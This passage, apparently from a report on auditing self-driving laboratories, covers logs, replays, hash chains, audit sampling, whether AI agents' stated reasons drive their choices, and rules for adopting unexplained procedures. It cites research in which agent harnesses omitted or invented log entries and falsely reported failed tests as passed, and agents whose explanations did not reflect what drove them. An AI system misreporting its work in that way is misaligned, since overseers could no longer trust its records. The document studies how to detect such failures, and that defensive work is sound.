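Their design also requires the software to save the proposal and the gate decision before sending a command. This is sensible because a program that sends the command first may crash before writing the log.

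Most of this, like the gate, was still a proposal. The group's basic log stored commands, device events and the raw data sent to and from the instruments, with the time each item arrived. It did not yet have the six linked event types, the checks on the complete chain or the replay methods.

### What a replay can confirm

A replay runs a recorded sequence again to see whether it comes out the same way. Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds.

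A dry run repeats only the checks. For the heating step, it should again block 90 °C and allow 70 °C. If it doesn't, someone has changed the rules or the record is wrong. A simulated replay sends the commands to a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory. It could show, for example, whether this heater can plausibly warm the flask from 25 to 70 °C in nine minutes. A hardware replay uses the real equipment, but only for operations on an approved list and with a person's permission.

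Neither replaying the analysis nor running a digital twin can confirm a physical result. Software can recalculate a yield from a saved measurement, but this doesn't show that the flask contained the product, because a false reading can be replayed too. The digital twin predicts only the effects that people have built into it, and the reason an unexplained procedure works may not be among them. Agreement between the twin and the experiment is also weak evidence if someone fitted the twin to the same data.

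A hardware replay provides new physical evidence, but it is a new experiment. The reagents are different and the equipment may have drifted, so a different result doesn't prove that the original record was falsified.

### Standards for records and instruments

Laboratories can base part of this record on PROV, a standard for describing provenance published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing data, which others can use to judge how far to trust it. The three basic parts of the model in *PROV-DM* are entities, activities and agents. In the heating example, the temperature curve is an entity, the heating is an activity, and the gate is an agent responsible for allowing it. A person can also be an agent.

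A record can follow the PROV standard and still be false. According to the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, a PROV record is someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid. The standard also has no direct way to express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), which proposes adding both relations. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to record what AI agents do within a larger workflow.

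SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, lists SiLA 2 as an open standard for communication between laboratory devices. Its most useful feature for an auditor is progress reporting. CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on*, an equipment maker's manual, explains that software can subscribe to progress reports while a device carries out a long command. A log can then include what happened during a 20-minute heating step as well as its start and end. Zhang and colleagues planned to support both PROV and SiLA 2 but had built neither connection.

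Companies in regulated industries have had to keep such records for years. A rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires electronic records to have secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. It also requires systems that can detect invalid or altered records.

### A record with only one author

The usual way to detect alterations is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint. *Traceable World State* (2026), a logging system for robots, calculates the hash of entry i as

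hᵢ = SHA256(C(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ))

where uᵢ is the content of the entry, vᵢ is the version of the log format, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. C writes them all in one fixed format, and SHA256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

Möller and colleagues' chemistry robot keeps a log of this kind. Each entry records who acted, what they did, when, and a hash of the robot's complete state before and after. Before any chemistry can start, a named technician has to check the vials and sign in with a PIN at the robot's computer, which the agent can't do remotely. When the software acts by itself, for instance by declaring a run dead, the log attributes the action to the system rather than to the last person who used it.

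However, anyone who can rewrite a whole hash-chained file can also recalculate every hash, and cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. A laboratory can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside.

The more serious problem is that a hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the records of AI agents that write software. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, usually writes the record too. They made one harness leave out or invent messages in 28 runs, and its hash chain passed the check every time. Without any interference, another widely used harness rejected some of the model's requests in 19 of 28 runs and recorded neither the requests nor the rejections.

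They solved this by keeping a second record that the harness could not edit, with separate logs of the messages to and from the model and of the processes the computer ran. By comparing the two records, they found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also tested a harness that falsely reported to both the model and the record that a failed test had passed. The message log contained the false report, but the process log exposed it in all 11 cases.

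These experiments involved short coding tasks, so the detection rates don't apply directly to laboratories. The principle should still apply, because laboratory software can also pass the same wrong reading to both the optimizer and the log. A separate thermometer with its own data logger would expose a heater controller that reported 70 °C while the flask stayed cold. This would be inexpensive for most self-driving laboratories.

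### What 877 records show

The Beijing quantum processor's 90-day log is a rare example of a long record. The language-model agent wrote the entries, but a fixed program recorded the verdicts after analysing the data. Each entry falls into one of four classes:

- **Accepted:** the result passed every check.
- **Warning or inconclusive:** the task produced a value, but it missed a criterion or nobody could judge it.
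- **Failed:** the task produced no acceptable value.
- **Not judged:** the entry has no verdict.

Guo and colleagues give the breakdown of the 877 entries only as a chart. The last category, entries without a verdict, deserves the most attention from an auditor, because some of those tasks may have gone wrong and a success rate that excludes them will be higher than one that includes them.

The processor's control software also saves the settings of every experiment in a separate data file. If the agent can't change these files, an auditor could compare them with the agent's log, much as Dai and colleagues compared their two records. The data are available from the team on request.

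The verdicts depended on both the atoms and the analysis program. When the agent wrote its own analysis scripts, it sometimes reported an experiment as failed because one attempt to fit a curve had failed. Its decisions became more consistent once the team made it use the laboratory's existing program, which retries the fit from different starting points. The record should therefore include the version of the analysis code used for each verdict.

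Guo and colleagues also set a good example by reporting the data they excluded. In one alignment test, they discarded any measurement in which the first camera image showed fewer than 60 per cent of the usual number of atoms. This removed 15 of 352 measurements taken before the alignment and 4 of 352 taken after it. The main result, a frequency, changed by less than 0.05 per cent, but removing those four measurements raised the time over which the signal fades from 50.2 to 58.1 microseconds. Because an exclusion can affect some results much more than others, an auditor should ask for the results both with and without the excluded data.

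### The audit, step by step

An audit should first check that the log is complete, because later checks can only test the runs it contains. Run numbers should have no unexplained gaps, every proposal should have a gate decision, and every command should have an outcome. The auditor should then compare the log with independent evidence, such as the camera's file numbers or the amount of reagent used. If the robot has used enough reagent for 60 runs but the log contains only 50, ten runs may be missing.

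Next, the auditor recomputes the score from the raw data. In Möller and colleagues' campaign, the software measured the size of a peak in each sample's spectrum and converted it to a concentration. For R0060 the peak size was 0.004362, so the concentration was

6,973 × 0.004362 − 5.4 ≈ 25.0 millimolar

The starting material was at 100 millimolar, so the yield was 25 per cent, which matches the log. Since the arithmetic was correct, the auditor would have to look for the problem with that run by going back to the spectrum and measuring the peak again.

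Recomputing with the team's own code repeats any mistake in it, as happened with the sign error in Quantum Moves. So the auditor also has to read the code, including the optimizer and every change to its objective. The same chemistry campaign began with a score of roughly

(yield / 100)^0.8 × (green score / 100)^0.2

where the green score, also out of 100, rewards using less reagent, light and time. Later it switched to yield alone. One early run had a yield of 15.8 per cent and a green score of 4, which gives 0.12. Another had a lower yield, 13.1 per cent, but a green score of 52, which gives 0.17. The switch reversed their order. Changing the goal was legitimate, but anyone who compares results from before and after the change needs to know about it.

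The auditor then checks a random sample. The team must not choose the sample or know in advance which runs are in it. If a fraction p of the runs are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, this chance has to be no more than 5 per cent when p is 0.01:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

so the auditor needs 299 clean samples. A single error raises the number considerably.

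| Claim, at 95% confidence | Samples needed with no errors | Samples needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% wrong | 59 | 93 |
| Fewer than 1% wrong | 299 | 473 |
| Fewer than 0.1% wrong | 2,995 | about 4,700 |

For a small archive, the auditor needs to check somewhat fewer entries, such as about 250 of the 877 Beijing records. Checking that many against saved data is feasible, but repeating the experiments may not be. One run in the chemistry campaign took 57 minutes, so 299 runs would take 12 days without a break. An auditor who can repeat only 20 experiments and finds no errors can claim only that fewer than about 14 per cent of the entries are wrong.

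The auditor also has to decide beforehand how close a rerun must come to the original. If the tolerance is so tight that an honestly recorded run fails one time in 20, a sample of 299 will almost certainly contain failures. The auditor also needs to check the winning procedure separately, since a random sample probably won't include it.

Finally, the auditor deliberately introduces faults, such as an unplugged thermometer or a request for 90 °C, to see whether the gate catches them. The hardware interlocks stay on, and the more dangerous faults should be simulated. The people running the laboratory shouldn't know when the faults will come. As with the reruns, the gate could catch all 20 of 20 faults and still have a miss rate of up to 14 per cent.

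The people and programs that review the log need a similar test. Dai and colleagues carefully altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI and human readers whether anything looked wrong. The best AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent. Careful reading is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the log with a second one.

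### When the model explains itself

Language-model agents also fill their logs with reasons for what they did. The log proves only that the model wrote them.

The invalid setting in R0042 is a good example. The instrument rejected a measurement time of 1.64 seconds and listed acceptable values, including 1.6. The agent concluded that the number was wrong and had the program changed to 1.6. The operator then pointed out that 1.64 seconds was correct for the fluorine protocol, which this reaction needed, but the program had used the instrument's default protocol. The agent had mentioned earlier that the protocol might need checking, but its diagnosis fitted the error message so well that a reviewer could easily have accepted it. Möller and colleagues also cite a catalyst search in which a language model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

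Reviewers can easily give an agent's explanations too much weight. When Dai and colleagues asked three AI models what share of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words, the models overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points.

A common claim in these logs is that the model chose an experiment because of earlier results. Researchers can test this by changing the results the model receives. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) describes agents that performed about as well with randomly shuffled results as they did with the real ones. Their success therefore depended little on the results, whatever reasons they gave for their choices.

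Newer models seem to do better. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that every language model tested on a gene-screening task did worse without the results of earlier rounds. In *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), Chan and Mora Jimenez asked a model to choose training settings for neural networks that solve physics equations. When they swapped the scores of settings the model had already tried, its next proposal changed in every case tested. Rewriting the same scores in another form had no comparable effect. But the model's first proposal, made before it had seen any scores, was close to the best that random search found, so good performance alone doesn't show that a model has learned from the experiments.

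An auditor can run the same test on a laboratory's own agent, using a saved history and no lab equipment. The auditor should first run the unchanged history several times to measure how much the agent's answers vary on their own. To test a specific reason the agent gave, the auditor should then change only the fact it cites. For example, if the agent wrote that it lowered the temperature because a peak was too broad, the auditor can give it the same history with a narrow peak. If it still lowers the temperature just as often, the peak's width was probably not the reason.

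## Deciding whether an unexplained procedure may be used

A procedure can have a confirmed gain, successful runs in two laboratories and a clean audit even though nobody knows why it works. Someone still has to decide whether to use it. Philosophers and doctors have debated a similar question for years, mostly about AI systems that make medical predictions.

### The case for relying on tests

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies patients' moods. The philosopher Alex John London uses both of these common examples to argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless those models bring some other benefit, according to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, who disagree with him in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

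Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that run and check them. *From understanding to justifying*, which is about forensic evidence, gives a general version called computational reliabilism. On this view, people may trust an algorithm that consistently gives scientifically valid results, even if it makes occasional mistakes. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes the reasoning as a demand that AI models meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

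Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that an opaque network does no harm if people treat its output as a lead and justify the result separately. In one example, a network predicted a property of mathematical knots with 78 per cent accuracy, against about 25 per cent by chance. Mathematicians used it to see which other properties mattered, then formed a conjecture that they had to prove without relying on the network. The argument arguably suits a fixed procedure better than it suits these networks. A ramp found by a black-box optimizer is like the conjecture, because a laboratory can test it without knowing how the software chose it. A controller that keeps adjusting its settings is harder to test in this way.

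Aspirin and lithium are famous because they worked, so they don't show how often unexplained treatments turn out badly. Doctors also don't rely on trials alone. Patients on lithium have regular blood tests because a harmful dose is not far above an effective one. The comparison with medicine therefore supports using an unexplained procedure within limits and with monitoring.

### The case for requiring an explanation

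In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. They borrow a test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists understand something if they have a theory of it and can recognize the theory's typical consequences without exact calculations. By that standard, a physicist who understands a cooling ramp can say roughly how a hotter cloud would affect it.

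This argument concerns the purpose of science and doesn't rule out using things that nobody understands. Krenn and colleagues accept that a record-breaking battery material could change an industry even if chemists couldn't apply its principles elsewhere. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares the situation to chess, where people trust an engine's move because the engine wins. The comparison is imperfect because laboratory equipment drifts, while the rules of chess stay the same.

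The practical argument is stronger. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, note that understanding lets people anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. Hatherley and colleagues add that a system that is accurate in tests won't necessarily improve patients' health, because the outcome also depends on how doctors respond to it. A less accurate system that doctors can interpret may help patients more.

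An unexplained laboratory procedure can produce more each week but less over a year, because its faults take longer to fix. Suppose a procedure that people understand makes 100 units a week, and an unexplained one makes 105. Each breaks once a year. The team repairs the familiar one in a day but needs four weeks to find the fault in the other. Over a year, the unexplained procedure makes 5,040 units and the familiar one about 5,180. If the team can switch back to the familiar procedure during those four weeks, the total rises to 5,440. Keeping the old procedure ready, along with people who can run it, removes much of this disadvantage.

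An explanation can also reveal a flaw that nobody thought to test for. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent system for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust in it, but the example also supports the case for explanations. Anyone who reads the rule will spot the flaw, while a test would find it only if someone thought to compare patients by car.

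Explanations can be wrong. For decades surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked just as well. In other cases, there may be no simple explanation to find. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that physicists have often found simple laws because they could study one scale of size or energy at a time. Much of chemistry and biology can't be separated by scale so neatly, and accurate predictions may be the best anyone can get there.

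*Putting explainable AI in context* summarizes a different reply to London from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that people can in principle replace any inexplicable model with an interpretable one. For laboratory procedures, the replacement can perform worse. The simpler gravitational-wave detector described earlier, for example, had half the sensitivity of the original.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heidari and Mohseni would allow a treatment that has passed clinical trials before anyone can explain it, as long as it is labeled in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far people may go beyond the tested conditions. The tests are direct evidence only for those conditions, so people need some other reason to expect the same result elsewhere, and an explanation is usually the best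 one.

A proof checker can confirm a mathematical theorem in every case it covers, even if nobody understands the proof. STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, still requires a video of an author explaining each paper, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Laboratory tests never cover every case, so an explanation of an experimental procedure also has a practical use, since it can help people judge whether the procedure will work in untested cases.

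### What drug regulators approve

Drug manufacturers already have rules for staying within tested conditions. A company can ask regulators to approve a design space, which EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, defines as the combination of materials and process settings "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". Only movement outside the design space counts as a change, which normally starts a regulatory process. A company can also register an acceptable range for a single setting. But *EMA´s Questions and Answers relating to Flexibility in Manufacturing Conditions* explains that if that range depends on another setting, both belong in a design space. This addresses settings that are safe separately but unsafe together.

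The definition asks for a demonstration, not a mechanism. However, companies that know more about their process get more freedom. An international guideline called Q12 sorts changes into four categories, which FDA, the US regulator, lists as prior approval, moderate notification, low notification and not reported. EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle* applies them to a machine that blends powders:

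| Change | Basic development data | More data, with a design space | Control based on measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New principle of mixing | Prior approval | Prior approval | Prior approval |
| New type of blender | Moderate notification | Low notification | Not reported |
| Batch more than ten times larger | Moderate notification | Low notification | Low notification |
| New blending speed or time | Moderate notification | Moderate notification if outside 10–20 turns a minute or 15–25 minutes | Not reported |

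PMDA, Japan's regulator, publishes the same guideline, which attributes the lighter requirements to reduced uncertainty and better risk management. In the right-hand column, which is the most relevant to an unexplained procedure, a company that reliably measures the result can change the speed without reporting it. A laboratory could adopt this approach, but only if it measures the result itself and not only a proxy.

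Official guidance for researchers can be much more general. Heidari and Mohseni cite the European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research (fourth edition, October 2026) among documents based mainly on accountability, transparency, confidentiality and verification. A laboratory can follow all four principles and still need its own rule for deciding when a procedure is being used outside the conditions in which it was tested.

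### A decision table

The table below is a proposal for such a rule. Minor harm means wasted time or materials, and serious harm means an injury, major damage or a dangerous product. Harm is reversible if people can undo it or contain it in time. Each row also includes the requirements of the rows above it.

| If the procedure fails | Evidence needed within tested conditions | Evidence needed outside them | Withdraw it if |
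|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, reversible: a lost run | A passed confirmation test | A short trial alongside the old procedure | It twice in a row does no better than the old procedure |
| Minor, irreversible: a rare sample used up | Enough successful runs on substitute samples to limit the likely failure rate | The same number of runs under the new conditions | It ruins a sample and the team can't find out why |
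| Serious, reversible: a bad batch that staff can hold back | An independent measurement of every batch, and a rehearsed way to stop | Tests in stages, then a new approval | A batch fails, or the measurement stops working |
| Serious, irreversible: an injury | A measured worst case that the equipment can contain, and approval from someone outside the team | None is enough for normal use; return to small, contained tests | It breaches a safety limit or trips an interlock, or anyone changes the materials or equipment |

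Under the last row, the team must explain the hazard but not the benefit. If the team can't work out the worst case, it shouldn't use the procedure where a failure could injure someone, however many runs have gone well. After 299 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. At 1,000 runs a year, that means up to ten failures, which hardly matters if each one only loses a cloud of atoms but matters a great deal if one could injure someone.

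"Outside tested conditions" should include untested combinations of conditions as well as values beyond the tested range. A new supplier or a new vessel also counts until someone has tested it. Moving beyond tested conditions in small steps is safer than in large ones because the team can stop after a bad result. In Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, Milad Abolhasani, who leads a robotic chemistry group, similarly advises that "you have to move step by step".

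The first row requires two poor comparisons because one could easily be bad luck. Suppose the new procedure is 5 per cent better and individual runs vary by 5 per cent. If the team compares six runs of each procedure every day, the new one will look no better about 4 per cent of the time. A rule that withdrew it after one such result would wrongly withdraw it about once every 24 days. With two consecutive results required, that would happen about once every 600 days.

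### Three procedures

The magneto-optical trap's sequence of 63 jumping settings is an easy case. A failed run wastes ten seconds, and the team confirmed the 81 per cent gain with a measurement that the optimizer hadn't used. The laboratory can therefore use the sequence in that trap without an explanation. Daily checks are practical because twelve comparison runs take only two minutes. Another laboratory should start with a short trial, because its lasers and magnets will differ.

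A new exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, belongs in the last row. In the flask from the discussion of interlocks, the reaction can warm the contents by at most 48 °C. If the recipe runs at 40 °C and the cooling fails, the flask can reach 88 °C. That may be acceptable if the mixture is stable up to 130 °C, but not if it starts to decompose at 80 °C. The team can measure both the heat released and the decomposition temperature without knowing why the recipe works.

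Good results in the flask don't carry over to a larger vessel. In steady operation, the mixture is hotter than its cooling jacket by

ΔT = qV / (UA)

where q is the heat released per second in each litre, V is the volume, A is the area of the cooled wall and U measures how easily heat passes through it. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the wall area. If U and q stay the same, ΔT is ten times as large, so a flask that ran 4 °C above its jacket becomes a vessel that runs 40 °C above it. The real difference could be worse, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. The team should therefore increase the scale in stages and measure the heat at each one.

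In the drug-making example, suppose an optimizer finds that running the powder blender at 12 turns a minute for 24 minutes gives a more even mix. These settings are inside the design space, so the company can adopt them without knowing why they work better, while still testing each batch as usual. Now suppose the optimizer prefers 8 turns a minute for 35 minutes, which is outside the design space. The powder gets almost the same number of turns, 280 instead of 288, so the mix should be just as good if only the number of turns matters. But that assumption is an explanation, and the company would have to test it before using it to justify a wider design space.

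### What an expert reviewer can catch

An expert can check the amounts and temperatures in a procedure without understanding why it works, but judging whether a strange step is useful is harder. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that human expertise is still vital for distinguishing a breakthrough from an exploit, but experts can be wrong about this. Krenn was convinced that the software's entanglement design was wrong, but it worked. A reviewer who doubts a strange step should therefore ask for an experiment if the step is safe to try.

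Experts also miss ordinary mistakes. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses language models to turn a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robot. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports tests of 20 versions on five experiments, with ten runs each. Results improved significantly when an expert systems engineer worked with the software, but the engineer still missed absent stirring commands, vial-cap settings assigned to the wrong plate, and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. Results were less accurate when non-experts answered the software's questions than when the software made those decisions itself.

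The study used one robot in one laboratory, so it doesn't give a general error rate for experts. The task was also easier than reviewing a discovered procedure, because the expert knew what each experiment was supposed to do. But the missed errors were simple enough for ordinary software to catch. Software can check that every plate has a stirring speed, for example, which leaves the expert more time for hazards.

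Reviewers can also rely too much on the machine's answer. Heidari and Mohseni cite Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 study of mammogram readers as evidence that seeing an AI's answer first can bias a person's reading toward that answer. They recommend that researchers form their own interpretation before consulting AI. A reviewer could similarly write down the main hazards and acceptable limits before reading the agent's reasons.

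Over time, reliance on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. In an experiment that Heidari and Mohseni describe, people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance were later worse at understanding and debugging it, and they didn't save significant time. Some chemists should therefore keep running reactions by hand so that people will still be able to review the reactions a robot runs.

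### When procedures arrive faster than reviews

Automation can easily produce more work than reviewers can handle. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that researchers using Big Kahuna can do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as would be practical by hand. If procedures arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to decision:

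W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The average time to a decision is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, where μ is the number of reviews that staff can finish in a week and λ is the number of procedures that arrive. If staff can finish ten and eight arrive, a decision takes half a week on average. At 9.5 arrivals it takes two weeks. At 12, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by two every week. Staff will then be tempted to approve procedures without reading them properly.

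The most effective remedy is to submit fewer procedures for approval. The search for cheaper protein tested 29,527 mixtures, but people needed to approve only the few they meant to use. A runtime gate can do the safety checks that the individual trials still need. The decision table then helps to set priorities among the procedures that are submitted. Software can approve those in the first row, with people checking a random sample, so that experts can spend their time on the last two rows. Heidari and Mohseni propose a similar order for explaining results, starting with those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, or that many other results depend on.

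They also allow for emergencies in which researchers skip the work of understanding altogether. The stakes have to be exceptional, those affected or their representatives have to agree through a democratic process, and the researchers have to disclose what they skipped and return to it later. A laboratory with a long queue wouldn't qualify, and should wait until it can review a dangerous procedure before using it.

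Automated checks can take over part of the review, but like interlocks that share a probe, they help much less if they fail together. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction p of bad procedures, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The fraction that gets past both is

p² + ρ p (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faulty procedures and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of faulty procedures will get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5 per cent will. A laboratory can estimate the correlation by giving both checkers the same deliberately faulty procedures.

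AutoLabs checks its finished instructions by giving them back to a language model with a checklist. This catches some errors, but the model may misread the same sentence twice, much as the A-Lab's two programs relied on the same X-ray scan.

Better checks use different information or a different method from the optimizer's. Examples include fixed code that compares every amount with the size of the vessel, and the separate thermometers and independent measurements described earlier. These checks cover only hazards that people have thought of, so a person should still decide whether to allow any procedure that uses a new material or a new kind of step.
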